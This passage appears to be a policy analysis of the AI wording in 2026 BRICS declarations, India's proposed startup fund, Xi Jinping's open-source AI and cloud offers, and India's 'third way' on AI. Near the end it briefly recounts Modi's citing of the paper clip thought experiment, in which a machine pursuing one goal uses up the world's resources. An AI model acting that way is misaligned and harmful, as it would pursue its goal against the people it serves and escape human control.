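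Assessments of the February text differ. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* argues that it fell far short of what the large developing markets needed and favoured the United States. It also reports that Brazil signed despite President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's reservations. Narayanan and Danish (2026) give a more favourable assessment in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a brief for the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries. They think the summit showed how developing countries' priorities can enter the global discussion, but they want the UN panel and dialogue to build on it. On either assessment, funding for access to AI remains unsettled, because the text lists voluntary projects without specifying who will pay.

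### The four texts side by side

The last column of the table relies on Xinhua's texts and webindia123's report, so a blank there is weaker evidence than a blank in the other columns.

| Topic | Rio AI statement, July 2025 | AI Impact declaration, February 2026 | Ministers' document, May 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN role | Central to AI governance; support for the panel and dialogue | No mention | None in the AI paragraph, except through the promise to implement the Rio statement | None reported in the AI passage |
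| Access to compute | Easier access to AI technology and "critical components" | More affordable "AI resources"; voluntary charter | More accessible "AI resources" | Probably as in May |
| Open source | Encouraged, including open models | Useful "where appropriate" | No mention | None reported |
| Safety | Names misuse, bias, fake content and AGI | Security, through voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy | Four general qualities; unnamed "potential risks" | The same four qualities |
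| Inequality | Within and between countries; concentrated control of AGI | Shared benefits; social empowerment | Fair future for all countries; AI may increase inequality at work | Fair future for all countries; inequality in a separate paragraph |
| Enforcement | None; countries apply the guidelines through domestic or international frameworks | None; "voluntary and non-binding" | None; promise to implement the Rio statement | None reported |

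None of the three earlier texts mentions chips or computing power by name. Open source faded from the texts after Rio, but Xi then built a proposal around it.

### Why the UN is missing from the AI passage

The BRICS wording on AI no longer mentions the UN, which looks like the biggest change since Rio. The texts give little support for reading this as a retreat, perhaps under American pressure.

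The United States is not a member of BRICS and had no vote on the ministers' wording. India hosted the February summit and then chaired BRICS, and the borrowed phrases suggest that its diplomats drafted the AI paragraph from the February text, which already left the UN out. If US objections shaped that text, which is plausible, they could have influenced the BRICS paragraph without any BRICS member asking for the change.

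The ministers did not object to the UN in general, either. In paragraph 52 of their document they underscored its central role in talks on the security of information technology, and in paragraph 49 they promised to implement a statement that gives it a central role in AI governance. Modi had called that statement "a positive step" in his speech in Rio. The leaders reaffirmed the UN's central role in the international system in paragraph 7 of Xinhua's full text. The drafters may also have seen less need for the old wording. At the time of the Rio summit, the panel and the dialogue still needed help to get started, but by May 2026 the General Assembly had created both.

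One detail points the other way. In paragraph 12 the ministers took note of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both bodies. The closest paragraphs of the September text, 7 and 8, do not mention it. Russia tried to amend the wider pact that includes the compact just before the General Assembly adopted it, so Moscow might have wanted the reference removed. But an official might also have cut it to shorten a long paragraph, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone.

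If a sentence survives from May to September, no member managed to change it, and probably none tried very hard. When a sentence disappears, however, comparing the communiqués doesn't reveal who asked for the change or what they gave in return. Finding that out requires the intermediate drafts or an account from someone at the negotiations.

On the war, the ministers recorded "differing views" in May, while in September the leaders restated their national positions and jointly called for restraint. Journalists reported the last-minute talks over Iran's and the UAE's positions, so readers can connect the new wording to an actual bargain. No comparable account of the negotiations over the AI paragraph has appeared.

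Very small changes in wording are the least reliable evidence that a government has changed its position. At Rio the leaders wrote of a "more equitable future" in the AI statement and a "more prosperous future" in the main declaration, though no government had changed its mind between the two. When the ministers copied the February sentence about international cooperation, they dropped the words "multistakeholder approach", the usual term for giving companies and civil society a place beside governments. China and Russia have long preferred to leave such matters to governments, which could explain the omission, but both had accepted "multi-stakeholder frameworks" in Rio.

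Translation can also make unchanged wording look new. Where the Chinese version of paragraph 7 has Xi's slogan, the leaders' English wording is the same as the ministers' in May, so the slogan only looks like an addition.

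## The startup fund and the innovation programme

India proposed a BRICS fund for startups in August 2026. In September the leaders welcomed "further consideration" of it but did not create it. The fund came up at several meetings in a row, so its progress is easier to follow than that of the AI paragraph.

### What the leaders agreed

The industry ministers met in Jaipur on 6 August. Prokerala's *10th BRICS Industry Ministers' meeting concludes in Jaipur, joint declaration adopted* (2026), an IANS report, lists their decisions, including an action plan for growth through startups. It says India "also proposed" an incubator network and a startup innovation fund. *BRICS Industry Ministers Meet in Jaipur Adopts Declaration* (2026), an ANI report based on the Indian commerce ministry's press release, lists the action plan among the outcomes but not the fund. The ministry would probably have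 mentioned the fund if the other countries had agreed to it.

The industry ministers' declaration noted only "consideration" of a fund, according to SuperKalam's *Dr Jitendra Singh Announces Unanimous Adoption Of 'Chennai Declaration'* (2026). SuperKalam is an Indian exam-preparation site, and this page summarises an official release on the science ministers' meeting in Chennai later that month. On 28 August, News Today's *Startup fund, digital agriculture among key BRICS outcomes* (2026) counted the fund among 20 major initiatives of India's year as chair, but still called it "proposed".

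The leaders moved the fund forward slightly. Business Standard's *Brics 2026* (2026) quotes the passage in which they welcome "the establishment" of the incubator network and "further consideration" of the fund "as a potential mechanism" to help startups. "Welcome" is warmer than "note", but the newspaper's headline that the declaration "backs" the fund slightly overstates the leaders' support, since they welcomed only further consideration of it.

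On Sunday, Modi told the BRICS+ session that "we proposed" a special fund for startups and innovation. The quotation is translated from Vesti's *Страны БРИКС предложили создать фонд для поддержки стартапов и инноваций* (2026), and "we" could mean India or the whole group. RIA Novosti took it to mean the group and wrote "BRICS countries" in its headline, but the Jaipur report suggests Modi meant India.

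The leaders did say something about how the fund should raise money. It would address gaps in financing at different stages of a startup's growth by encouraging public and private finance on a voluntary basis, so no government has to pay. Most of the other terms are still open:

| Term | Position in reports of the summit |
|---|---|
| Size | No figure |
| Contributors | Public and private, all voluntary; no pledges |
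| Manager | None |
| Eligible firms | Startups at early and growth stages; no detailed criteria |
| Form | No choice between direct investment and investment through other funds |
| Timetable | None |

*Fundo do Brics para startups pode abrir nova rota de capital* (Azevedo, 2026) reports that India, as chair, wants the fund to support AI, digital infrastructure, health, clean energy, and solutions to urban and climate problems. The startup passages that Business Standard quotes do not mention AI, so it would be wrong to call this an AI fund.

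On 15 September, Azevedo still treated the fund as a proposal. China will soon take over as chair and be responsible for any further consideration of it, but has no particular reason to hurry an Indian idea. Modi complained about this kind of loss of momentum at the summit.

### How such a fund could work

The fund could invest directly, with its own staff choosing startups and buying shares in them. Governments would keep close control, but the staff would have to judge a diagnostics company in Cairo and a battery company in Pune equally well. The staff would also face constant arguments about which country's firms were getting the money.

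The alternative is a fund of funds, which puts money into existing venture capital funds and lets their managers choose the startups. The managers know their markets and can bring in private investors. But the governments pay the costs of both the fund of funds and the funds it invests in, and they have less say over what the money supports.

India already uses a fund of funds at home. In February 2026 the Indian cabinet approved a second one, with 100 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion) for deep technology, manufacturing and early-growth startups, according to a notice published with narendramodi.in's *Text of PM's remarks at BRICS Business Council*. If Indian officials write the first draft of the BRICS rules, they will probably start from this model.

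In a much weaker version, the fund would hold no common money, and each government would support its own startups under a shared BRICS label. BRICS already pays for joint research this way, according to SuperKalam's *BRICS STI Framework* (2026). A project needs partners from at least three members, and each country's funding agency pays its own researchers, so no money crosses a border. (The site counts ten members and leaves out Indonesia, so its details need some caution.) The leaders' language about "encouraging" voluntary finance is compatible with this version too.

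Many startups fail, so the contributors also have to agree on who bears the losses. The simplest rule is to share losses in proportion to contributions. Governments can instead take a "first loss" position, in which public money absorbs losses before private investors lose anything. This makes private investors much more willing to join, but taxpayers bear more of the risk.

### A worked example

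The figures in the second column of this table are all assumptions, chosen to show how a fund of funds turns contributions into investments. BRICS has published no comparable figures.

| Step | Assumed figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Six governments pay $50 million each | $300 million |
| The fund's own costs | 5 per cent over its life | $285 million left |
| Private investors | Add $1 for every $1 from the fund | $570 million in venture funds |
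| Venture managers' fees | 20 per cent over ten years | $456 million left to invest |
| Investment per firm | $4 million over several rounds | 114 firms |

If a quarter of these firms worked on AI, that would be about 28 firms across eleven countries. Four million dollars pays a small team for a few years, perhaps to adapt an existing model to a local language. It is far too little to train a leading model.

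Without the private investors, the same fund would reach 57 firms. A direct fund with running costs of 25 per cent would reach 56. On these assumptions, the choice of structure barely changes the number of firms, while the private money doubles it.

If the 114 investments eventually return $400 million, the venture funds will have lost $170 million of the $570 million they took in. If the governments and private investors share the loss equally, the governments lose $85 million, plus the $15 million they spent on running the fund. If the governments take the first loss, they lose $185 million of their $300 million, including the running costs, and the private investors get all their money back.

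### Currencies and sanctions

The example is in dollars, but the members have eleven currencies, and a startup's value can rise in one while it falls in another. If a Brazilian firm doubles in value in reais while the real loses 20 per cent against the dollar, a contributor counting in dollars gains only 60 per cent. India and China also restrict capital flows across their borders, so moving money in or out could require official approval. The fund could avoid much of this by spending rupees only in India and reais only in Brazil, but it would then be little more than a set of national funds.

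Sanctions are harder to work around. SuperKalam lists Western sanctions on Russia and Iran among the obstacles to BRICS cooperation on technology. Dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which must block those that involve sanctioned parties. Banks elsewhere are often just as careful, because they do not want to lose access to dollars. A pension fund in São Paulo might well refuse to invest alongside an Iranian state agency, even in good startups.

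BRICS could hardly adopt rules that excluded Russia and Iran by name, since both would have to agree to them. With voluntary contributions, either government could stay out of the common pool or support its own startups from a separate account, and the other members would not have to expel it.

### What the New Development Bank could do

The New Development Bank (NDB) is the obvious candidate to run the fund or invest in it. The five original BRICS members founded the bank, which opened in Shanghai in 2015. RIA Novosti reported that the leaders stressed the bank's growing role in their declaration. Business Standard's account of the startup passage does not mention any role for the bank in the fund.

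The bank's founding agreement allows it to buy equity as well as to lend. In 2020 it committed $100 million to a fund of funds run by India's National Investment and Infrastructure Fund, so it has some experience with this structure and could use it for a BRICS fund. It could also manage the governments' contributions in a separate account, which would protect its own balance sheet from failed startups. It has issued bonds in yuan and rand, which would help it match currencies.

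Startups are still an awkward fit for the NDB. The bank raises much of its money by selling bonds, and it needs a good credit rating to borrow cheaply. Its staff mostly assess large loans for projects such as power, transport and water, and checking a $4 million stake in a software company might take nearly as much work. The NDB also lends for digital infrastructure, and a data centre with steady customers suits a development bank far better than a two-year-old company does. Its most useful contribution to AI may therefore come from infrastructure loans rather than the startup fund.

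Running the fund through the NDB would not solve the sanctions problem either. The bank paused new transactions in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Its membership also differs from that of BRICS. In 2025 Bangladesh and Algeria belonged to the bank, while Iran and Saudi Arabia did not.

### The rest of the innovation programme

India's other projects need much less money than a fund, and most of them put people in touch with one another. NE Herald's *Piyush Goyal says India will launch BRICS startup forum this year* reports that Goyal, the Indian commerce minister, promised the BRICS Startup Forum in 2023, when South Africa was chair. India launched a Startup Knowledge Hub under the forum on 31 January 2025, according to StratNews Global's *India Participates In 9th BRICS Industry Ministers’ Meeting In Brasília*. The foreign ministers welcomed that launch sixteen months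 later, in May 2026, as The Mainstream reported, and the leaders praised the hub's "strengthening" in September. Such repeated praise makes a year's list of outcomes look longer than it is.

The Incubator Network is meant to connect incubators, which give young companies space and advice, and to help their startups sell in other BRICS countries. India proposed it in Jaipur, and the leaders welcomed its establishment five weeks later. That is quick for BRICS, and the members may have agreed only to have a network. BRICS had already promised "incubator-to-incubator" contacts in its innovation action plan for 2025 to 2030, so the network could be partly a new name for existing work. The leaders also backed a virtual Youth Startup Platform and linked it to the startup fund, which does not exist yet.

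The most useful project for AI researchers could be the Global Research Advanced Infrastructure Network, or BRICS GRAIN. In the South African Government's *Deputy Minister Nomalungelo Gina calls for stronger BRICS science cooperation*, officials describe it as a future mechanism for mapping and sharing research facilities, with AI among the fields to benefit. If the facilities include supercomputers, a university in Addis Ababa could in principle run its models on a machine in another member country. SuperKalam's longer article describes such access as already available. The site's summary of the official release mentions only progress towards putting GRAIN into operation, which is more believable. India funds its own AI computing power through a national scheme, the IndiaAI Mission.

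In 2025 the BRICS science ministers welcomed proposals for a federated social network, shared data storage and a Brazilian "ambassador" scheme for supercomputing, according to their declaration. Each country was to support them as it saw fit. SuperKalam's summary of the 2026 meeting mentions none of the three. The proposals may well have survived, since a short summary leaves out a lot, but people outside the working group can't easily check.

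Research cooperation also favours the members that already spend most on science, because each country pays for its own side of a project. SuperKalam puts research spending at about 1.30 per cent of GDP in the UAE and 0.27 per cent in Ethiopia. A joint call for AI projects is therefore worth much less to an Ethiopian team than to an Emirati one.

India has moved further on agriculture. FinTech BizNews' *Innovation From ‘Lab To Land’* reports that the members are setting up a BRICS Network on Digital Agriculture, which will cover AI, mapping data and digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as identity and payments). The Indian Institute of Technology Delhi will coordinate it, which is an advantage because BRICS has no secretariat.

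Education is a smaller part of the programme. The leaders called for safe and ethical use of AI in education, according to Business Standard. Hindustan Times' *Brics nations to explore new university ranking system, back start-ups* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a shared digital repository for research and explore a new university ranking system.

Published reports mention a signed financial agreement for only one of these projects, the BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences. India joined the centre on 4 February 2026 through a trust fund agreement with the UN Industrial Development Organization, according to Machinist's *India joins BRICS Centre for Industrial Competencies to support manufacturing and MSMEs* (2026). The centre offers manufacturers training and help with new production methods, and AI is only part of its work.

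| Project | Link to AI | Stage by mid-September 2026 | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Innovation Fund | One of several target sectors | Under consideration | None |
| Incubator Network | Indirect | Leaders welcomed its establishment | None |
| Youth Startup Platform | Indirect | Leaders backed it; launch to come | None |
| GRAIN | Possible shared computing | In preparation | None |
| Research repository | Could hold datasets | Leaders agreed to set it up | None |
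| Digital Agriculture Network | AI for farming | Coordinator chosen | None |
| Centre for Industrial Competences | Exchanges on AI in industry | At work; India joined in February | Trust fund, amount not reported |

Xi's cloud platform and engineers' alliance are not in the table because they belong to his own proposals.

### The science academies' statement

The Indian National Science Academy (INSA) and twelve other science academies discuss AI for sustainable development in their *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the year's most detailed BRICS document on the uses of AI. Eight of the thirteen academies are from BRICS members and five are from partner countries (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam). No academy from Iran, Saudi Arabia or the UAE endorsed the statement. The signatories give no reason for this, and academies from those three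 countries may not have taken part.

They cover five fields: materials and manufacturing, health, climate, agriculture and disasters. Some of the uses already exist, such as AI that screens for tuberculosis or examines images of the retina. The academies warn that medical systems can be biased or work poorly for local patients, and that disaster forecasts depend on historical records, which poorer countries often lack. They want AI to support the advisers who visit farmers, not replace them.

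The academies are blunter than the leaders about who has AI, writing that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms", which deepens the digital divide. Their remedies include joint research, exchanges of researchers, and multilingual foundation models (large general-purpose models) trained on material from developing countries. They are closer to the governments on regulation, and want each country to regulate AI according to its own circumstances.

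They also suggest a BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network, including academies from partner countries, to run pilot projects, test AI tools and develop shared standards and ethical guidelines. They call the network only "one possible mechanism" and do not propose a budget, host or starting date. The academies can begin some of this work themselves, such as comparing test results or exchanging researchers. Training a large multilingual model would take far more computing power, and they would need their governments to pay for it.

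## What Xi Jinping proposed

In New Delhi, Xi Jinping offered to help other BRICS countries develop and use large language models of the kind the science academies want, which China already produces. He made the offer on Sunday 13 September, in the first of five proposals. The day before, he had proposed a separate initiative on AI in industry. China published both speeches in full, in Chinese and English, so there is little doubt about what Xi offered. But he gave each proposal only a few sentences, so it is much less clear how they would work.

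### Saturday's initiative on industry

In his speech on Saturday, Xi proposed a "BRICS initiative of AI-empowered new industrialization". He also urged BRICS countries to cooperate on AI, encourage open source and "keep the initiative firmly in our hands". The official English text, *Jointly Shouldering the Responsibility of the Times* (2026), has one paragraph on AI and is mostly about other subjects, including the war in the Middle East and the reform of global institutions.

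New industrialisation is a Chinese planning term for upgrading industry with new technology. Xi said China hoped for more results in research and applications, and for deeper cooperation on industrial and supply chains. He did not name an industry, a project or a partner.

BRICS already has a working group on smart manufacturing, so the part about factories adds little. The part about supply chains probably matters more to China. A car plant in Indonesia that runs on Chinese robots and software will keep buying Chinese parts and updates for years, and Indonesia's government will be harder to persuade to join any American effort to shut China out. Xi made this connection himself when he attacked "decoupling" and "small yard, high fences" in the same paragraph. Biden administration officials used the second phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of sensitive technologies, such as advanced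 chips.

In the English text of Saturday's speech, Xi says that China "has developed" international AI application centres with BRICS and others, but the verb in Xinhua's Chinese text does not make clear whether the centres are finished. They probably are not, since Xi announced them only in July, as part of a five-year programme.

### Sunday's five proposals

Xi's Sunday proposals overlap with the industrial initiative, but he offered them separately. The table follows the official English version of his second speech, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026).

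| Initiative | What Xi offered | His wording |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source and inclusive AI | An open-source AI community, cooperation on large language models, seminars and courses | China "will be a pioneer in establishing" the community |
| Trade and investment | A partnership of special economic zones, with a shared portal and coordinated policies; a forum on trade in services | China "proposes" the partnership and "will hold" the forum in 2027 |
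| Digital industry | A cloud platform, digital skills training, technical exchanges | China "will push for" the platform |
| Intelligent manufacturing | Help with smart factories and with standards | China "stands ready to assist" |
| Science and technology talent | An engineers' alliance and a youth exchange programme | China "proposes" the alliance and "will launch" the programme |

Xi used "will" for things China can do alone, such as hosting a forum or inviting young scientists, and "proposes" for things that need other governments. The forum is the only item with a date, and it is not specifically about AI.

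The special economic zone partnership is also only loosely related to AI. In these zones, a government offers investors lower taxes and simpler customs rules. China opened its first ones in 1980. The "intelligent portal" would presumably be a website where investors could compare zones in different countries.

The engineers' alliance could be useful because its members would train engineers jointly and recognise each other's competency standards. An Ethiopian engineer might then work on a Brazilian project without qualifying again. Chinese contractors would also find it easier to bring their own engineers to projects abroad, which not every host government would welcome.

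China's proposed "digital ecosystem cloud platform" might be a shared computing service that a university could use to run AI models, or it might be a trade directory with some software attached. A cloud platform normally rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, and the English name could cover all of that. Xinhua's Chinese text of Sunday's speech has something closer to "digital industry cloud platform", and Xi grouped the platform with skills training and bringing companies together. He did not mention chips or data centres. The day before, the leaders had only noted a Chinese proposal for a digital ecosystem cooperation network. The two proposals could well be related, but Xi did not link them.

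### The open-source AI community

Xi said that, under the AI initiative, China would support cooperation in developing and applying large language models, hold specialised seminars and run training courses. He also stated a broader goal of building "an open ecosystem for AI".

Even the word "community" is uncertain, because Xi's Chinese term, *zhuanqu*, means a dedicated zone or section. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translates it as "zone". A community has members who contribute and usually have some say in how it runs, whereas a section could be a page on a Chinese website where companies post models for BRICS users to download. China could open such a page on its own, but it would need the other members' consent to make it an official BRICS body.

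Xi did not say who would host the community. If the servers were in China, Chinese law would apply to whatever users uploaded. He also did not mention licences, which determine whether a company in São Paulo may sell a product built on a shared model or only experiment with it. He promised no money, and no computing power for developing the language models.

Xi also did not say who would decide which models the community accepted, or what to do about dangerous or bad ones. A Chinese ministry, a committee of all eleven members and a group of volunteer programmers would probably decide differently. Nor did he say whether the ten partner countries, which were present, could join. Membership hardly matters for downloads, because anyone can use a model on the open internet, but it does matter for training places and any votes. He gave no starting date.

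Leaders often leave such details to officials, so their absence does not show that the offer is empty. The speech is good evidence that China intends to do something under this name and wants other countries to take part. Chinese ministries and companies also treat a public promise from Xi as guidance on what to work on, which makes some activity fairly likely. The speech is not evidence that any other government asked for the community, accepted the offer or set aside money for it.

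The summit declaration gives the idea some indirect support. The leaders called for cooperation on making AI accessible, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report. The declaration therefore seems to keep the foreign ministers' wording on access from May.

China could build on the existing China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) reports that the center set up a committee of companies in July 2025. The center would be an obvious host, but Xi did not mention it on either day.

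The training could also draw on Xi's offer in July of 5,000 places for developing countries on AI courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about seven for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Seven trained people can make a difference in a small ministry but cannot staff a national AI industry. Xi did not say whether the BRICS courses would be in addition to the 5,000 places.

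### How sharing could help, and create dependence

Suppose Ethiopia's health ministry wants a chatbot to answer nurses' questions in Amharic but cannot afford to train a leading model from scratch. Its engineers can instead download an open-weight model, whose weights already reflect a great deal of general language and medicine, and fine-tune it by training it briefly on Amharic medical texts. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the original training. The engineers can then test the model on questions that nurses really ask before putting it to use.

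Xi's proposals could help with different parts of this job. The community could supply the model and perhaps a set of Amharic texts that had already been cleaned up. It could also help the ministry avoid mistakes, if a team in Indonesia had published what went wrong when it adapted the same model. The courses could supply engineers who know how to fine-tune and test the model. The cloud platform could supply the machines, if it includes any.

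Hardware is a serious obstacle to running the largest models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than any ordinary server has on its AI chips. Smaller models run on a single machine and would be good enough for many of the nurses' questions, but a ministry that wanted the best available model would probably have to rent servers from a cloud provider.

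Renting a platform could make Ethiopia dependent on its operator. If the chatbot ran on a Chinese platform, the operator could raise the price, change the terms or cut off the service, and by then the clinics might have reorganised their work around the chatbot. Patients' questions would also pass through servers outside the ministry's control. An American cloud company would have the same power, and the United States has a record of cutting off foreign customers, so renting from an American company would also be risky.

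Training creates a milder dependence. Engineers tend to keep using the tools they learned first, and an office whose staff know one family of models has to spend time and money to switch to another. Shared standards for smart factories could have a similar effect if Chinese companies wrote them around their own equipment.

Models also reflect some of their developers' choices. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often avoid questions about Taiwan or follow the official line. This matters very little for a question about an antibiotic dose, but it would matter more if a school used the same model to teach history. Fine-tuning can change such answers once someone has noticed them.

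### Beijing's case against closed technology

Xi had made a fuller argument for openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He described AI as an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The argument is that a few countries should not keep the benefits of something built from everyone's knowledge. He wanted help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". He also compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but did not dwell on how unevenly the gains from the steam engine were shared.

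He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", presumably meaning the United States. Xi wanted countries to encourage open source so that all sectors and businesses, old and new, could benefit economically from AI.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and said he wanted AI to remain "always under human control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. So he accepts that a government may restrict AI because it is dangerous, but objects to restrictions meant to hold back a rival.

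Governments rarely admit that their own restrictions are overstretched. American officials defend their chip controls by pointing to military uses of AI, and China cited national security when it tightened its export controls on rare earths in 2025. Xi gave no test for telling a reasonable restriction from an overstretched one, so each side can keep describing its own controls as prudent and the other's as bullying.

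Some reports state Beijing's case more bluntly than Xi did. According to the BRICS platform's summary, China criticised countries that disrupt AI supply chains with blacklists, closed ecosystems and technology curbs. Xi did not mention blacklists or closed models in Shanghai or in either summit speech. SUN MEDIA's *中國領銜金磚國家開源 AI 倡議* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, attributes the criticism to Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen argued that such measures could fragment the global supply chain and widen the technology gap.

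An open-source community would help with only one of Chen's three targets. Users of a closed model reach it through its developer's servers, so the developer, or a government with power over it, can shut out a whole country. Open weights largely solve that problem. Blacklists restrict sales to named companies, and chip controls limit the computing power a country can buy. Downloading a free model does not help a company get advanced chips that it is barred from buying.

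Developers also keep models closed for reasons unrelated to excluding poor countries. They want to recover their training costs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also block someone who is using it to plan a cyberattack, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing is considering limits on China's own models, so it seems to accept some of this reasoning.

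### Openness as a bid for influence

Several journalists read Xi's offer mainly as a bid for influence. Stan describes a "China-led open-source AI bloc", and SUN MEDIA sees an attempt to counter American dominance with a cheaper alternative. Jagran's Hindi newspaper article *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) treats the offer as diplomacy that would build up China's image in technology and give developing countries access to AI.

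Free models can bring China commercial and diplomatic influence. Developers who build on a Chinese model are more likely to buy Chinese cloud services and support, and their practices can become technical standards. China may also earn goodwill that helps it in UN negotiations on AI rules. Fortune reported that people in developing countries find Chinese open models appealing and often more affordable than American ones.

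Chinese writers are fairly open about the political side. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era*, a commentary on the Shanghai conference, credits models such as DeepSeek with breaking "the monopoly of discourse held by certain countries". In Chinese political writing, discourse often means the power to set the terms of a debate. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists wider global influence as a motive for BRICS cooperation on AI, along with economic development and escape from technical constraints and rules that rich countries impose. These are motives for the group as a whole, and Brazil or India might share all three.

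There is also a business motive. The first thing the China-BRICS centre's company committee produced was a framework to guide AI companies expanding abroad.

The evidence that China wants influence is therefore strong, but that alone is a weak objection to its offer, since countries usually expect something in return for aid, cheap loans or free technology. A government deciding whether to accept has more reason to ask what it would lose if relations with Beijing went bad.

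Supporters of open models have a good answer to part of that question, because users can copy the models and keep them. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan describe China's approach to building AI capacity in the Global South as open source combined with local deployment, in which users run the models on their own machines. They use Brazil and Indonesia as cases of "sovereign AI", in which the state leads AI development to keep its independence. A ministry with its own copy and its own servers does not need Beijing's permission to keep using the model. Some licences make this explicit, such as Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that grants perpetual and irrevocable rights as long as users follow its terms.

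The answer works less well for the rest of Xi's proposals. The table covers the case where China, or a Chinese company, stops cooperating after a country has come to rely on it.

| What China might supply | What the country would still have |
|---|---|
| Downloaded models | Working copies, which would gradually fall behind newer models |
| Help with fine-tuning | The adapted model and the local data |
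| Courses | Trained people, if they have not emigrated |
| A cloud platform | Only what it had copied elsewhere |
| New versions | Nothing beyond the versions it already had |
| Factory standards | Machines that still work but may not fit other suppliers' equipment |

A country in this position could also look for another supplier. Mistral in France and several American companies, including Google and OpenAI, have released open-weight models, and a competent team can move its data to one of them. These alternatives give China a reason to keep its terms attractive, although moving a whole health service off a cloud platform quickly is much harder.

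Xi offered a library of downloadable models and a shared cloud in the same speech. The charge that China is using such offers to make other countries dependent on it is fairly weak for the models and much stronger for the cloud. A cautious government could take the models and the courses and keep its important services on machines it controls, if it can afford the machines.

### Steps since September

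News reports on the community after 14 September cover only the speech, with no sign of a launch, a host or a list of members. However, Chinese officials may be drafting a plan, and a new section on a Chinese website for sharing models could easily go unnoticed abroad.

India had not yet responded when Jagran published its report on the day of the speech. The next day, Chinese analysts discussed the potential for cooperation, not an agreement, with Global Times. They said the two countries share interests in open-source technology and digital infrastructure but would need more political trust to cooperate, as Deng (2026) reports in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*.

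A few months without news are normal for a plan of this kind. WAICO involved a signed agreement between governments, and Xi said in Shanghai that it had gone from a vision to a reality in one year. An online collection of models and a few courses should take less time. According to the BRICS platform's summary, Beijing is expected to return to AI governance at the 2027 summit.

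## India's third way and its answer to China's offer

India already had an AI programme when Xi offered BRICS an open-source AI community. It subsidises domestic models, rents out computing power cheaply and shares its public digital systems with other countries. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) calls this a "third way", a path between Washington and Beijing that India proposed at its AI summit in February. The label is the newspaper's, and Modi does not use it in published accounts of his BRICS speeches, though much of what he said fits it.

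### What Modi said at the BRICS summit

Modi said fairly little about AI in New Delhi. His opening remarks on Saturday, reported in IANS's *BRICS at its coming of age moment* (2026), did not mention it. He said BRICS was "not against anyone" and asked the members to draw up ten proposals for reforming global governance by the next summit, without saying whether any should concern AI. China will chair BRICS while the members draft the proposals, so it will have considerable influence over them.

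That evening he posted on X that BRICS would deepen cooperation in AI, digital public infrastructure and other fields, according to Prokerala's *New Delhi Declaration reflects confidence in BRICS that is wider in reach* (2026). Prokerala's *BRICS Summit* (2026) reports that on Sunday he said he wanted the new agriculture network to adapt AI, mapping technology and digital public infrastructure to farmers' needs.

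In the same speech, with Xi sitting beside him, Modi warned that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hold back common growth. When he said something similar in July 2025, Telangana Today's *No country should weaponise critical minerals, technology or supply chain* took it as implied criticism of China, which had suspended exports of speciality fertilisers to India and restricted rare earth exports. Modi named neither China nor the United States in his speech, and the word "technology" fits American chip controls at least as well, so his warning could apply to both.

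India's four priorities as chair were resilience, innovation, cooperation and sustainability, and AI was not among them. News On AIR's *India to host 18th BRICS Summit* (2026) also reports the slogan "Humanity First". According to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi Warns Against Weaponisation Of Technology, Calls For Inclusive Growth* (2026), India also wanted solutions developed within BRICS to be adaptable and accessible for the rest of the Global South. These aims are so broad that almost any project could meet them.

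Modi had been more specific about AI in June, when he spoke at the G7 summit in Evian, France. The Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026) gives the official text of the speech. He said that "democratic nations" should have access to frontier models, the most capable ones, so that they could protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. He also asked for common standards and testing frameworks, like those in civil aviation, and for AI's benefits to reach all of the Global South.

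American companies make most of the frontier models, so the request for access was mainly a request to Washington. Access for democracies would also exclude China, Russia, Iran and several other BRICS members, by most definitions of democracy. India asked the rich democracies for the best models and BRICS for cooperation on farming and startups, which suggests that it expects advanced AI to come from the rich democracies.

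### Why India hosted the AI Impact Summit

The February summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of advanced AI. India was the first developing country to host one, and it shifted the emphasis towards who benefits from AI. In *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (PMINDIA, 2026), Modi calls for the priorities of the Global South to be at the centre of AI governance and says India sees technology as a means of service rather than power.

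He made three suggestions there. First, AI training should respect "data sovereignty" and use a trusted global data framework. Second, companies should make their safety rules visible and verifiable, a "glass box" instead of a black box, though he did not propose a penalty for companies that kept their rules hidden. Third, clear human values should guide AI. Here he cited the paper clip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up the world's resources making them.

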